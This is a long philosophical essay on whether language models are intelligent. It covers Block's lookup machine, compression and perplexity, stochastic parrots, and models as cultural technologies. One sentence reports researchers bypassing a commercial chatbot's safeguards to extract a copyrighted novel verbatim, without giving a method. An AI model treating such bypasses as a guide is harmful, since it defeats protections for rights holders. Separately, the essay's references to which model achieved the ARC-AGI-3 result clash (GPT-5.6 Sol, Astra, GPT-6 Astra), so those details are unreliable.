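Records can be more closely connected to a mind than library books usually are. Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe two people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything important in a notebook that he always carries. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes.

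Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does the same job as her memory. They don't think every record qualifies, but Otto always carries his notebook, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what it says. Few people use a library that way, though someone who looks everything up on a phone may come closer.

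A critic can reply that Otto merely has a very good tool, and that he believes only that the address is in the notebook. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right, the notebook is only part of Otto's mind. It has no mind of its own and can't act on the address without him.

Tests of language models raise the same issue. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of letting its model GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. The settings changed only the model's access to its own records, not its parameters.

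Constantin's headline credits Astra's higher score to the "harness", the software around the model. Clark and Chalmers could answer that this is like crediting Otto's notebook with finding the museum. The harness would score nothing without the model. The model does much worse without its records, as a human tester probably would without any memory of the previous move. It seems fairer to say that the test measured the model and harness together.

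### A machine that looks up every reply

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagined a machine that consists of little more than records. Its programmers list every typed conversation that could fit into an hour. The list is finite, because a keyboard has only so many characters and people can type only so fast. The programmers keep the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense, even if the other person types nonsense. Each time the person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and sends the next line, until the hour is up.

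Block used this machine against the view that intelligent conversation is all there is to intelligence:

1. Suppose that intelligence is simply the ability to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types.
2. A machine could have this ability by looking up every reply in a list.
3. Such a machine would have no intelligence of its own.
4. So intelligence is not simply the ability to reply sensibly.

The third step appeals to intuition, but the intuition is supported by the fact that the programmers thought of or approved every clever remark the machine sends. Block compared the machine's intelligence to a toaster's and concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

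Legg and Hutter conclude the opposite. By their formula, a giant table of answers that succeeded in a huge range of environments would count as highly intelligent, and they "simply do not care" how it did so. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know what a machine can accomplish, but it doesn't show that Block is wrong about the everyday concept, and the other three definitions support him. The machine starts with all the answers, so by Chollet's formula it faces almost no generalisation difficulty and scores close to zero. In Cattell's terms it has an immense stock of crystallized results and no fluid intelligence. For Krakauer and colleagues it would be the extreme case of doing more with more.

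### The size of the table

Block's list would be very long. If a conversation has 100 steps and only ten sensible ways to continue at each step, there are 10 possible conversations after one step, 100 after two, and 10^100 after a hundred. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store an entire conversation, only one in every 10^20 conversations would fit.

The machine never needs a choice of replies, so the programmers could save space by storing only one for each remark. If the person makes 50 of the 100 remarks and has ten options for each, the table shrinks to 10^50 conversations, about the number of atoms in the Earth. But a person who can type anything has far more than ten options. With a thousand options for each remark, the total rises to 10^150.

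The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defended conversation as a test of intelligence by appealing to the impossible size of the table. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argued that no physically possible machine could pass a reasonably long test by memorising conversations, so a real machine that passes can't be Block's. He suggested adding a condition that the machine be of feasible size. Legg and Hutter mention David Dowe's related proposal to require the machine to hold a compressed representation of its subject.

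Block had already considered the objection about size in 1981, and he answered that his point is conceptual. If intelligence were just the ability to converse, anything with that ability would be intelligent, including machines that are physically impossible in our universe. In a universe large enough to hold the table, the machine could converse but would still have no intelligence of its own.

Block and Shieber both seem to be right, because they answer different questions. Block shows that conversing well is not the same as being intelligent, and Shieber that it can still be good evidence of intelligence, much as smoke is good evidence of fire even though a theatre can produce smoke without one.

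The arithmetic applies to language models long before the hundredth step. With ten ways to continue at each step, possible conversations outnumber DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters by the thirteenth step and its 33 trillion training tokens by the fourteenth. Models do memorise some passages, but a model that can respond sensibly in any of these conversations must work out at least some of its replies from something more compact than a list of stored replies.

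A system can handle situations that nobody entered into it without being intelligent. Chollet describes a table that responds to a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and copying its response. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game, but it fails when nothing stored is similar enough. In 2019 Chollet thought that neural networks were much like this table. That view is hard to reconcile with today's best models solving games whose rules and goals they have to discover, unless their training included similar games. Ordinary conversation is a poor test of whether a model works like the table, because so much of it resembles earlier conversations.

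## Whether compressing human writing amounts to intelligence

A language model cannot store a list of every sensible reply, so it has to store what it learned in a shorter form. This is compression, which means describing data in fewer bits by exploiting its regularities. Some researchers believe a system that compresses human writing well enough would be intelligent for that reason alone. Others think such a system would only hold a copy of what people wrote.

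### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

The surprisal of a token with probability p, −log₂ p bits, is also the length of the best code for it, because short codes are scarce. If a telegraph office uses the code 0 for one message, every other code must begin with 1, so that message uses up half of all possible codes. A two-bit code uses up a quarter, and an n-bit code 1/2ⁿ. Codes are shortest on average when each message's share of them equals its probability, so a message with probability p gets a code of −log₂ p bits.

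Suppose a lighthouse keeper wants to send the mainland sixteen days of weather, with F for fog and C for clear: FFFFFCCCCCCCFFFF. The first day costs 1 bit, since fog and clear are equally likely. After that the weather stays the same thirteen times and changes twice. The length of the message depends on how well the keeper forecasts each day from the day before:

| Forecast | Thirteen days without a change | Two changes | Total, with the first day |
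|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and clear equally likely | 13.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 16.00 bits |
| Same weather as yesterday, 7/8 | 2.50 bits | 6.00 bits | 9.50 bits |
| Same weather as yesterday, 999/1000 | 0.02 bits | 19.93 bits | 20.95 bits |

The keeper who has noticed that weather tends to last sends the shortest message. The overconfident keeper would have done better to assume nothing.

With the second forecast, a day without a change requires only 0.19 bits, but bits can only be sent whole. Arithmetic coding solves this by encoding the whole message at once. The keeper divides a line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for every possible sixteen-day log, each with a width equal to that log's probability. Under the second forecast, the segment for this log is 1/726 wide. Each bit sent halves the part of the line where the segment could be, so about ten bits identify it. Greene notes that for long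 texts, the encoded length is within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. The receiver makes the same forecasts, divides the line in the same way and recovers the log exactly.

Conversely, any compressor can serve as a predictor, because giving a message an n-bit code in effect assigns it a probability of 1/2ⁿ. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor.

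But the receiver needs the forecasting rule as well as the message. If the mainland doesn't have the rule, the keeper must send it too, and any rule longer than 6.5 bits would cancel the saving on a log this short. Over several years of weather, the rule would save more bits than it takes to send.

### Language models as compressors

An ordinary text file uses eight bits for each character. Far fewer would be enough, because people can often guess what comes next. Mahoney (1999) cites experiments by Claude Shannon in 1951 and by Thomas Cover and Roger King in 1978, which put the information in English at no more than about 1.3 bits per character. He thought that people used their knowledge of the world to make these guesses. Completing "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge as answering "What are roses?", so he proposed text compression as a test of AI.

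Compression is a stricter test than Turing's conversation test in one respect. A machine could pass for human by always giving the most likely reply, but a good compressor must also assign accurate probabilities to the less likely replies that people sometimes choose.

Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used a language model to compress images and speech. They combined arithmetic coding with the predictions of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model trained mainly on text. This method reduced small pieces of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their original size, compared with 58.5 per cent for PNG, a standard image format. It reduced recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. The team attributed these results to the model's ability to pick up patterns from its input as it goes along.

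These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, whose 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the model had to be sent along with the pictures, PNG would give a smaller total unless there were more than about 900 gigabytes of pictures. Chinchilla is therefore not a practical replacement for PNG, but the experiment is still good evidence that a text model can find regularities in unfamiliar data.

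*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared how many bits per character various language models needed to encode text with their scores on standard tests. The relationship was nearly linear, both for the average score and within three areas, including programming and mathematics. "Intelligence" in the title means the average test score, so the paper found that models that compressed text better also scored higher. More training would probably improve both, and the correlation alone can't establish that better compression caused the higher scores.

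Test scores also depend on things that compression doesn't measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) examines five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. The number of bits needed to encode the right answer depends only on that answer's probability, but the score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4, so encoding it takes 1.32 bits. The model picks that answer if it gives three wrong answers 0.2 each, but not if it gives one of them 0.5.

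### Compression and ability since 2022

OpenAI's published figures cover a longer period and much stronger models. They are log-perplexities, which Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average surprisal in natural logarithms instead of base 2. Perplexity is e raised to that number. GPT-4o's log-perplexity of about 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens.

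The acceleration that Cotra and colleagues found in February 2026 increased the annual fall in log-perplexity from about 0.022 to about 0.156, which means perplexity went from falling roughly 2 per cent a year to falling 14 per cent. If compression and intelligence were the same thing, we would expect the models' abilities to have improved slowly until early 2026 and then much faster.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's figures, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. Capabilities also didn't jump when perplexity began to fall faster in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the research organisation METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's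 Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, has a break in its trend at that point.

METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens when working on a problem. Getting better at this could raise test scores with little change in the quality of the underlying predictions. The curve may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small.

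Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026) gives the numbers in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*:

| Model | Log-perplexity before later training | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
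| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models compress almost equally well, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. GPT-4.5 compresses better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Kaplan concludes that the measure tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

These numbers are consistent with Pachocki's view that later training harnesses what the compressor has learned. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model access it. But if they are right, a base model's perplexity measures something more like potential than intelligence, and two models with the same potential can differ greatly in what they can do.

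Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two influences. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download and predicted their scores on the Epoch index from log-perplexity and release date, which together accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best such models. Perplexity on code, web text and other material gave much the same result, so OpenAI's choice of code probably matters little. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to the leading companies' closed models.

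He also gives an example of how a capable model can fail at compression. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so any text with a Z in it has infinite perplexity, however capable the model is in every other way.

### How much a model stores

A model can predict a sentence because it has memorised it or because it has learned something general that makes the sentence likely. Perplexity on new text mostly measures general learning. To measure memorisation, John Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings of bits (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). Random strings have no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. As the training data grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

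They then trained models on real text. The models memorised it until they reached capacity. When trained on more text than that, they memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting passages they hadn't been trained on.

A model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes, at 3.6 bits per parameter. Developers may train a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60 terabytes of text at four bytes per token. Text is repetitive, so its compressed size is a fairer comparison. At 1.3 bits per character, the text still takes up nearly 10 terabytes, about 2,700 times what the model can hold. The model therefore can't be relying mainly on recall for what it does well across all that text.

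The argument is weaker for the largest models. If the same figure held for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its 1.6 trillion parameters could store 720 gigabytes. Its 33 trillion training tokens would compress to around 21 terabytes, so the model might have room for a thirtieth of them. This extrapolation is uncertain because Morris and colleagues measured much smaller networks of a simpler design, but a thirtieth of the training text would still be an enormous amount.

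Even a small model, with 8 billion parameters, could hold about 50,000 novels if it stored nothing else. An 80,000-word novel has about 450,000 characters, which take up about 585,000 bits at 1.3 bits each.

Researchers have recovered nearly all the text of some books from language models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely they were to continue word for word. Most models had not memorised much of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract books from commercial chatbots. They bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards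 and obtained nearly all of the same Harry Potter novel. GPT-4.1 produced only a small part of it before refusing to continue.

These findings fit the storage figures. Storing a passage uses capacity once but improves prediction every time the passage appears in training. People have copied and quoted famous novels all over the web, so memorising them improves many predictions, whereas memorising an obscure page that occurs once would use the same space to improve prediction only once. A model therefore stores some texts and generalises over the rest. The average of one bit per 520 tokens doesn't show whether a particular answer came from storage or generalisation, especially if thousands of people have written about the subject in nearly the same words.

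### The claim that compression is intelligence

Marcus Hutter, who proposed the formula for universal intelligence with Shane Legg, has run a prize since 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia. An entry's size includes the program that unpacks it. Otherwise, someone could submit a single bit as the compressed file, along with a program that contains the whole sample and prints it. That entry would count as perfect compression even though the program, like Block's lookup machine, would have no intelligence of its own.

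Hutter's reasons for connecting compression with intelligence run roughly as follows:

1. To choose well, an agent has to predict what will follow from the things it might do.
2. The shortest description of what it has observed so far gives the best predictions.
3. So the better an agent compresses its observations, the better it can choose.

The second step is Occam's razor, which Legg and Hutter also built into their formula. Even if both premises are true, they show only that compression is one part of intelligence. A weather service may forecast a storm perfectly, but a ship's captain still has to decide whether to sail. The argument therefore supports using Hutter's prize to measure progress better than it supports the slogan that compression is intelligence.

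Everyday file compressors are a counterexample to the idea that compressing human writing amounts to intelligence. A program such as gzip can shrink English text to about a third of its size, yet nobody believes it understands English. It replaces each string of characters that occurred a little earlier with a note of how far back to look and how much to copy.

Hutter's supporters can answer that gzip compresses text badly because it finds only repeats. It can't use arithmetic to shorten a file, even one full of sums like "seventeen boxes of three make fifty-one". They could even credit gzip with a minute amount of intelligence, as Legg and Hutter do with very crude learners. But this answer abandons the idea that compression itself is what matters, because it makes intelligence depend on which regularities a compressor finds and whether it can use them for anything else.

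Krakauer and colleagues list compression among five signs that a system has developed a new level of organisation, but they require the model to contain the compressed representation and use it. Low perplexity, which is measured from outside the model, would not be enough.

### The blurry copy

The writer Ted Chiang made the best-known case against the thesis in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (The New Yorker, 2023). He begins with a photocopier that a German construction company used in 2013. The original floor plan gave three rooms different areas, but the copy showed the same area for all three, though every digit was sharp. The copier saved memory by storing similar-looking patches only once, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one.

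Chiang thinks of a language model as a copy of the web made by the same sort of compression, called lossy because it permanently discards detail. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, is lossy too. When the details needed for an answer are gone, the model fills the gap with something plausible, as the photocopier did. He also suggests that the blur makes the model seem cleverer than it is. A student who puts the textbook in other words seems to understand it better than one who recites it, but a model has to use other words because it hasn't kept the original ones.

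Chiang is right that a trained model is a lossy compression of its training text. A predictor with arithmetic coding lets the receiver recover every character, but only because the code for each text contains corrections for whatever the model failed to predict. Developers discard those corrections after training and keep only the model.

Chiang recognises, however, that a model can lose detail and still understand its material. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is to work out how arithmetic works and store a short program that does it. He argued that the models of the time had not done this, because they often failed at sums with large numbers, which a model that had learned to carry the one would get right. That was good evidence in 2023, but it no longer supports a general conclusion about models that can solve research problems in mathematics. A model may still have learned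 the principles of one subject and only an approximation of another.

### The stochastic parrot

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) make a different objection in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities). They describe a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to taking text as an expression of somebody's thoughts.

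The argument assumes that meaning connects forms, or words in a certain order, with something outside language, such as things in the world or what a speaker wants. Training text contains only the forms, so a learner that receives nothing else can't work out what they connect to, however well it learns to predict them.

This objection doesn't depend on blurriness, so greater accuracy doesn't answer it. A better reply is that the order of words depends partly on the world. People write that ice melts in the sun because it does. Lupyan and colleagues cite research in which language models learned relationships between perceptions, and between causes and effects, that many scientists had thought impossible to learn from text. They argue that a system forced to predict text well learns the structure that produced the text, or "the world through human eyes".

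The reply shows that a model gets a good deal of information about the world from text. It doesn't show that the model's words refer to anything, and better predictions won't persuade someone who thinks reference requires direct interaction with things. The 2021 description also fits pretraining better than reinforcement learning, where a program's score depends on whether it works, not on which words usually go together.

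### From the record to what produced it

Writing is an incomplete record of thinking. A published proof leaves out the weeks its author spent on failed approaches. A system could become very good at predicting the wording of proofs without acquiring the ability to find them.

Small differences in compression can hide large differences in ability because perplexity averages over all tokens. Suppose a model encodes a 1,000-token proof in 1,500 bits. Most of the tokens are routine, but one names the idea on which the proof depends. If the model gives that token a probability of 1/2, the token takes 1 bit to encode. A second model that matches the first on every other token but gives this one a probability of 1/1024 needs 10 bits for it. The second model's total is only 0.6 per cent higher, yet it would rarely produce the idea needed to prove the theorem.

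Defenders of the thesis, however, argue from the same example that once a model has learned all the routine parts of a text, it can save more bits only by predicting the difficult ones. The shortest description of the text's regularities would then have to include a model of what produced them.

Compressing a record can recover its cause, but only the parts of the cause that affect the record. For example, a harbour's records might list the time and height of every high tide for a century. Someone who wanted to store them briefly would notice that high tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, and that the highest ones come twice a month. A good enough description would contain the cycles of the moon and sun, although neither appears in the records, and could be used to predict next year's tides. It would not contain the fact that the moon is made of rock, because that makes no difference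 to the tides.

The cause of human writing includes people's reasoning. The reply's weak point is the word "shortest", because no program can find the shortest description of an arbitrary text, and training doesn't search for it. Training adjusts parameters until predictions are good, and a large collection of rules of thumb may predict well enough.

### Looking inside the predictor

Evidence about how a network makes its predictions would decide the matter. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on lists of legal moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet they could read the position of the discs from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in the new position. It had evidently built a model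 of the board and was using it to predict moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) got a less encouraging result in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* when they trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always proposed turns that a driver could make. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from these predictions contained streets that couldn't exist, some of them passing over others. The networks had compressed ordinary journeys very well without learning the city's street layout, and they did much worse when the researchers forced them to take detours.

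Large language models are much harder to examine. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who found "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. That is evidence against the model relying on a compact set of principles, though some of the complexity may come from how we describe it.

Another condition in the taxi experiment helps to explain the difference. Networks trained on random routes through the city recovered a more accurate map than those trained on efficient ones, because random routes include unusual situations where rules of thumb fail. Human writing probably includes both text that rules of thumb can predict, such as birthday greetings, and text that they can't, such as sums that no one has written down before.

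## Library or thinker: language models as a cultural technology

A language model that has compressed a great deal of human writing resembles a library in that people can use either to find out what other people know. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think the resemblance goes much further. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, this team of a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist groups large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. They consider it a basic mistake to discuss such models as intelligent agents.

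Every technology is cultural in the sense that people learn it from each other. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Shalizi (2025) reserves the term "cultural technology" for one that changes how people pass things on, as writing and sound recording did. Steam power greatly affected culture but is not a cultural technology in this sense. A social technology, such as a market or a civil service, coordinates what many people know and decide. Farrell and colleagues think large models are both cultural and social technologies. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters it learned from, and with the workers who rated its answers.

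Reduced to its premises, their argument is:

1. Intelligent agents perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and form new goals.
2. Large models summarise and rearrange what people have already recorded.
3. So large models are not intelligent agents but a means for people to use what others have found out.

Farrell and colleagues also explain why a chatbot seems like someone. People find large social systems hard to think about, so they turn them into characters, as when a newspaper reports that the market is nervous. Chatbots continue this habit, which also produced Hercules and Peter Rabbit. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could in principle be an agent, since human brains can do it, but deny that today's models will become agents just by getting bigger. Shalizi, more bluntly, thinks that worrying about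 uncontrollable language models makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

Shalizi borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to a person and dies with them, whereas intellect is intelligence that a community has stored in shared signs, habits and methods. Barzun's example is the alphabet, which took repeated acts of intelligence to produce. Millions of people who could never have invented it learn it, while Charlemagne, who was certainly intelligent, never learned it. Shalizi thinks large models have learned nearly all of our formulas, templates and stereotypes, and so give people access to intellect but not to creative intelligence.

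This seems to describe much of what people use chatbots for. But the conclusion in step 3 follows only if a model does nothing but summarise and rearrange, and if nothing that works this way can be an agent.

### Prices, grain and other coarse-grainings

Farrell and Shalizi describe the summarising more exactly in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They call the result a coarse-graining, a simplified representation of something complex that is meant to keep its most important features.

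A price is the classic example, which they take from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Suppose frost kills coffee bushes in Brazil. The price of coffee rises, and a café owner in Leeds orders less of it without ever hearing about the frost. The price has coordinated people who will never meet. But nobody could infer the frost from the price, because a dock strike could have raised the price just as much. A price can also leave out something important. Unless the state taxes carbon, for instance, the price of a flight does not reflect the harm its emissions do.

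The details that a coarse-graining leaves out can affect who gains from it. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crop, mixed just enough good grain into poorer grain for the mixture to qualify for a more expensive grade. The grades ignored differences in quality within each grade, so the elevator owners could profit from differences they had not paid the farmers for. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how.

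Farrell and Shalizi see a language model as a coarse-graining of the text it was trained on. Developers train it to perform well on average, so it gives up some accuracy in rare situations to do better in common ones. Farrell and Shalizi therefore expect models to do worst with anything genuinely new, perhaps without any sign that something has gone wrong.

That prediction is worth testing, but using coarse-grainings doesn't by itself distinguish a technology from a thinker. Farrell and Shalizi point out that no organism can perceive its surroundings in full detail. Macaques, for example, signal submission to one another, so the troop can keep track of who would beat whom without remembering every fight. Human concepts also leave out detail, as when we call an animal a dog and ignore nearly everything else about it.

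### Children, models and new uses for tools

Not all supporters of the cultural technology view expect models to fail at new things. A post by Farrell, which *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes at length, distinguishes four versions of the view. Leif Weatherby, for instance, thinks the most important properties of language don't depend on the world it describes, which suggests that a model loses little by having no contact with that world. In Gopnik's version, this lack of contact is the main limitation.

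Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) tested this version early on, in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They distinguished imitation, which spreads existing knowledge and skills, from innovation, which produces new ones through contact with a changing world. A culture needs both, because without innovation there would be nothing worth imitating. They predicted that models would be good at imitation and worse at innovation.

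One question in their experiment on tools was how to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is the one that would work. In the imitation part, participants chose the object that went best with the usual tool. In the innovation part, they chose the object they would use instead of it. The participants were 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models. Each model answered every question six times, with the options in a different order each time.

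| | Chose the object that goes with the tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

All five models did worse than the children at both tasks, and the gap was wider on innovation. On that task, text-davinci-003 scored below the one-third expected from guessing, so it must have favored the associated object over the correct one. Yiu and colleagues concluded that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough for this kind of innovation.

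Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, interpreted the same figures differently. GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, but the children scored 10.5 points below the adults, and nobody had concluded from that gap that children can't find new uses for tools. The researchers wrote 20 new questions, so that the answers couldn't have been in any model's training data, and made the test harder by adding a second misleading object to each question.

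In their second experiment, 101 people answered 88.2 per cent of these questions correctly. GPT-3.5 scored 46.7 per cent. GPT-4o scored 81.3 per cent, and 86.0 per cent when the researchers told it to assess each object before choosing, which was not significantly different from the human score. When the number of objects to choose from increased to nine, people scored 79.1 per cent and GPT-4o scored 71.0 per cent.

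The models' explanations show what changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one question, the right substitute for a broom was a wig. GPT-3.5 never chose it, giving as its reason that a wig is a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool. GPT-4o always chose it in the version with step-by-step assessment, on the grounds that the strands could work like bristles. But both models did very badly on a question about cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. They tended to choose a peeler over a ruler, which their explanations described as too blunt, whereas 80 per cent of people chose the ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to know what a thin, hard edge does to a soft vegetable without ever having handled one.

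A much larger test, *CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026), produced lower scores. It gave ten models about 14,000 household problems, each of which required using an object in an unintended way, such as opening a sealed box with the tip of a key. The models had to name both the object and the part to use. On average they chose the right object 51 per cent of the time, but the right object and the right part only 19 per cent of the time. They did better when the unusual use was relatively common, as Farrell and Shalizi's account would predict.

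These scores are hard to interpret, because GPT-5.2 wrote both the problems and the answers. It started from an unusual use and made up a situation to suit it, and a further check removed problems where another object or part seemed better. But when GPT-5.2 took the test, it found the official answer only 18 per cent of the time. Finding a use may be harder than writing a problem around one, or many of the problems may have other reasonable answers that were marked wrong. GPT-5.2 was also the strongest OpenAI model tested, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones.

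Yiu and colleagues' preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes a second experiment, about discovering causes. Children used a virtual machine that lit up and played music when they put certain blocks, called blickets, on it. Sometimes one block was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. The machine and the word were both new, so nobody could have told the children how it worked, but even four-year-olds found out by trying things. Several language models received the children's results in words, such as which blocks had made the machine light up, and struggled to identify the blickets.

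The small games of ARC-AGI-3 also come without instructions. They test a similar ability but are more demanding, because the player has to choose the experiments as well as interpret them. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, achieved with software that preserved its reasoning, shows that the failure of 2023 did not reflect a permanent limit on language models. But newer models have also learned from images and from trial and error, so their success doesn't show whether text alone is enough, or how far imitation alone would have taken them.

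Lupyan and colleagues give a reason why even training on text may do more than pass on information. Language seems to give people some of the means of thinking. Children born deaf who have no contact with a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with working out what others think. Adults who lose language after a stroke can find it hard to pick out a single feature that two things share, such as the colour of cherries and bricks. These findings fit the authors' view that learning to predict text well means learning the structure behind it. If they are right, minds not only consult intellect, in Barzun's sense, but also become intelligent partly by taking it in.

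### A name that nobody had used before

Language models constantly write new sentences, which a photocopier never does. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a mere cultural technology could do this and still produce meaningful text. A library has no beliefs or intentions, so if models are like libraries, any meaning their output has must be derived from people, like the meaning of a shopping list.

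They first defend the library view. If a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in every copy of the book, even a copy made by accident when a loose page blows into a faulty photocopier. A simple program that replaces the name in a sentence about Shakespeare with another at random might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This sentence is false and probably new, but it has a meaning, because the words keep the meanings people gave them and the sentence keeps its structure.

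A program that picked every word at random would be different, because any proper sentence it printed would be an accident. Lederman and Mahowald think language models are more like the program that replaces names. They produce intelligible text because they learned from intelligible text, and would produce gibberish if developers trained them on gibberish. So a model can write new sentences whose meaning still comes entirely from human authors.

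New names are a harder case. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and tell them true facts about the person without revealing who it was. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it is very unlikely that anyone had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. They suggest a purer case, in which a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

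A defender of the library view has to find a person whose intentions give the new name its reference. Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- **The raters** whose feedback shaped the model. But a model without such feedback could probably do the task too.
- **The developers**, who may have intended that whatever the model wrote should have a meaning, much as the maker of a thermometer intends every reading to be a temperature. But then two identical models could differ in whether their words meant anything, if one team wanted a chatbot and the other only wanted to measure how probable sentences are.
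- **The user**, who asked for a new name. But if a random process had happened to produce the same request, the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well.
- **The reader**, who works out who is meant. They find this the most promising answer, but a reader can also understand a sentence in the sand that nobody wrote.

Another possible answer is that "Marion Starlight" is short for "whoever did all these things", and the words for those things have inherited their meanings in the ordinary way. This explains how a reader can identify Robespierre, but not how the model came to list facts that fit one man. That list suggests that something in the model was already specific to him.

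The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, which Dennett and Davidson held in different forms, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives a good, economical explanation of what it does. Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should take such cases as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, and so are more like librarians than libraries. They don't claim that interpretationism is true.

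Block's lookup machine is a difficulty for this argument. Supposing that it had beliefs would be a very simple way to explain its conversation, although it only finds stored replies. Someone who thinks the machine has no beliefs will want to know how GPT-4 produced the name before concluding anything from it. Even so, the example shows that the library view has to become more complicated to explain something a child can do in a guessing game.

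### Whether an aggregate can be intelligent

People often say that a language model is only an aggregate of what others have written. Whether this counts against its intelligence depends on whether an aggregate can be intelligent, and the obvious way to test that is to look at groups of people.

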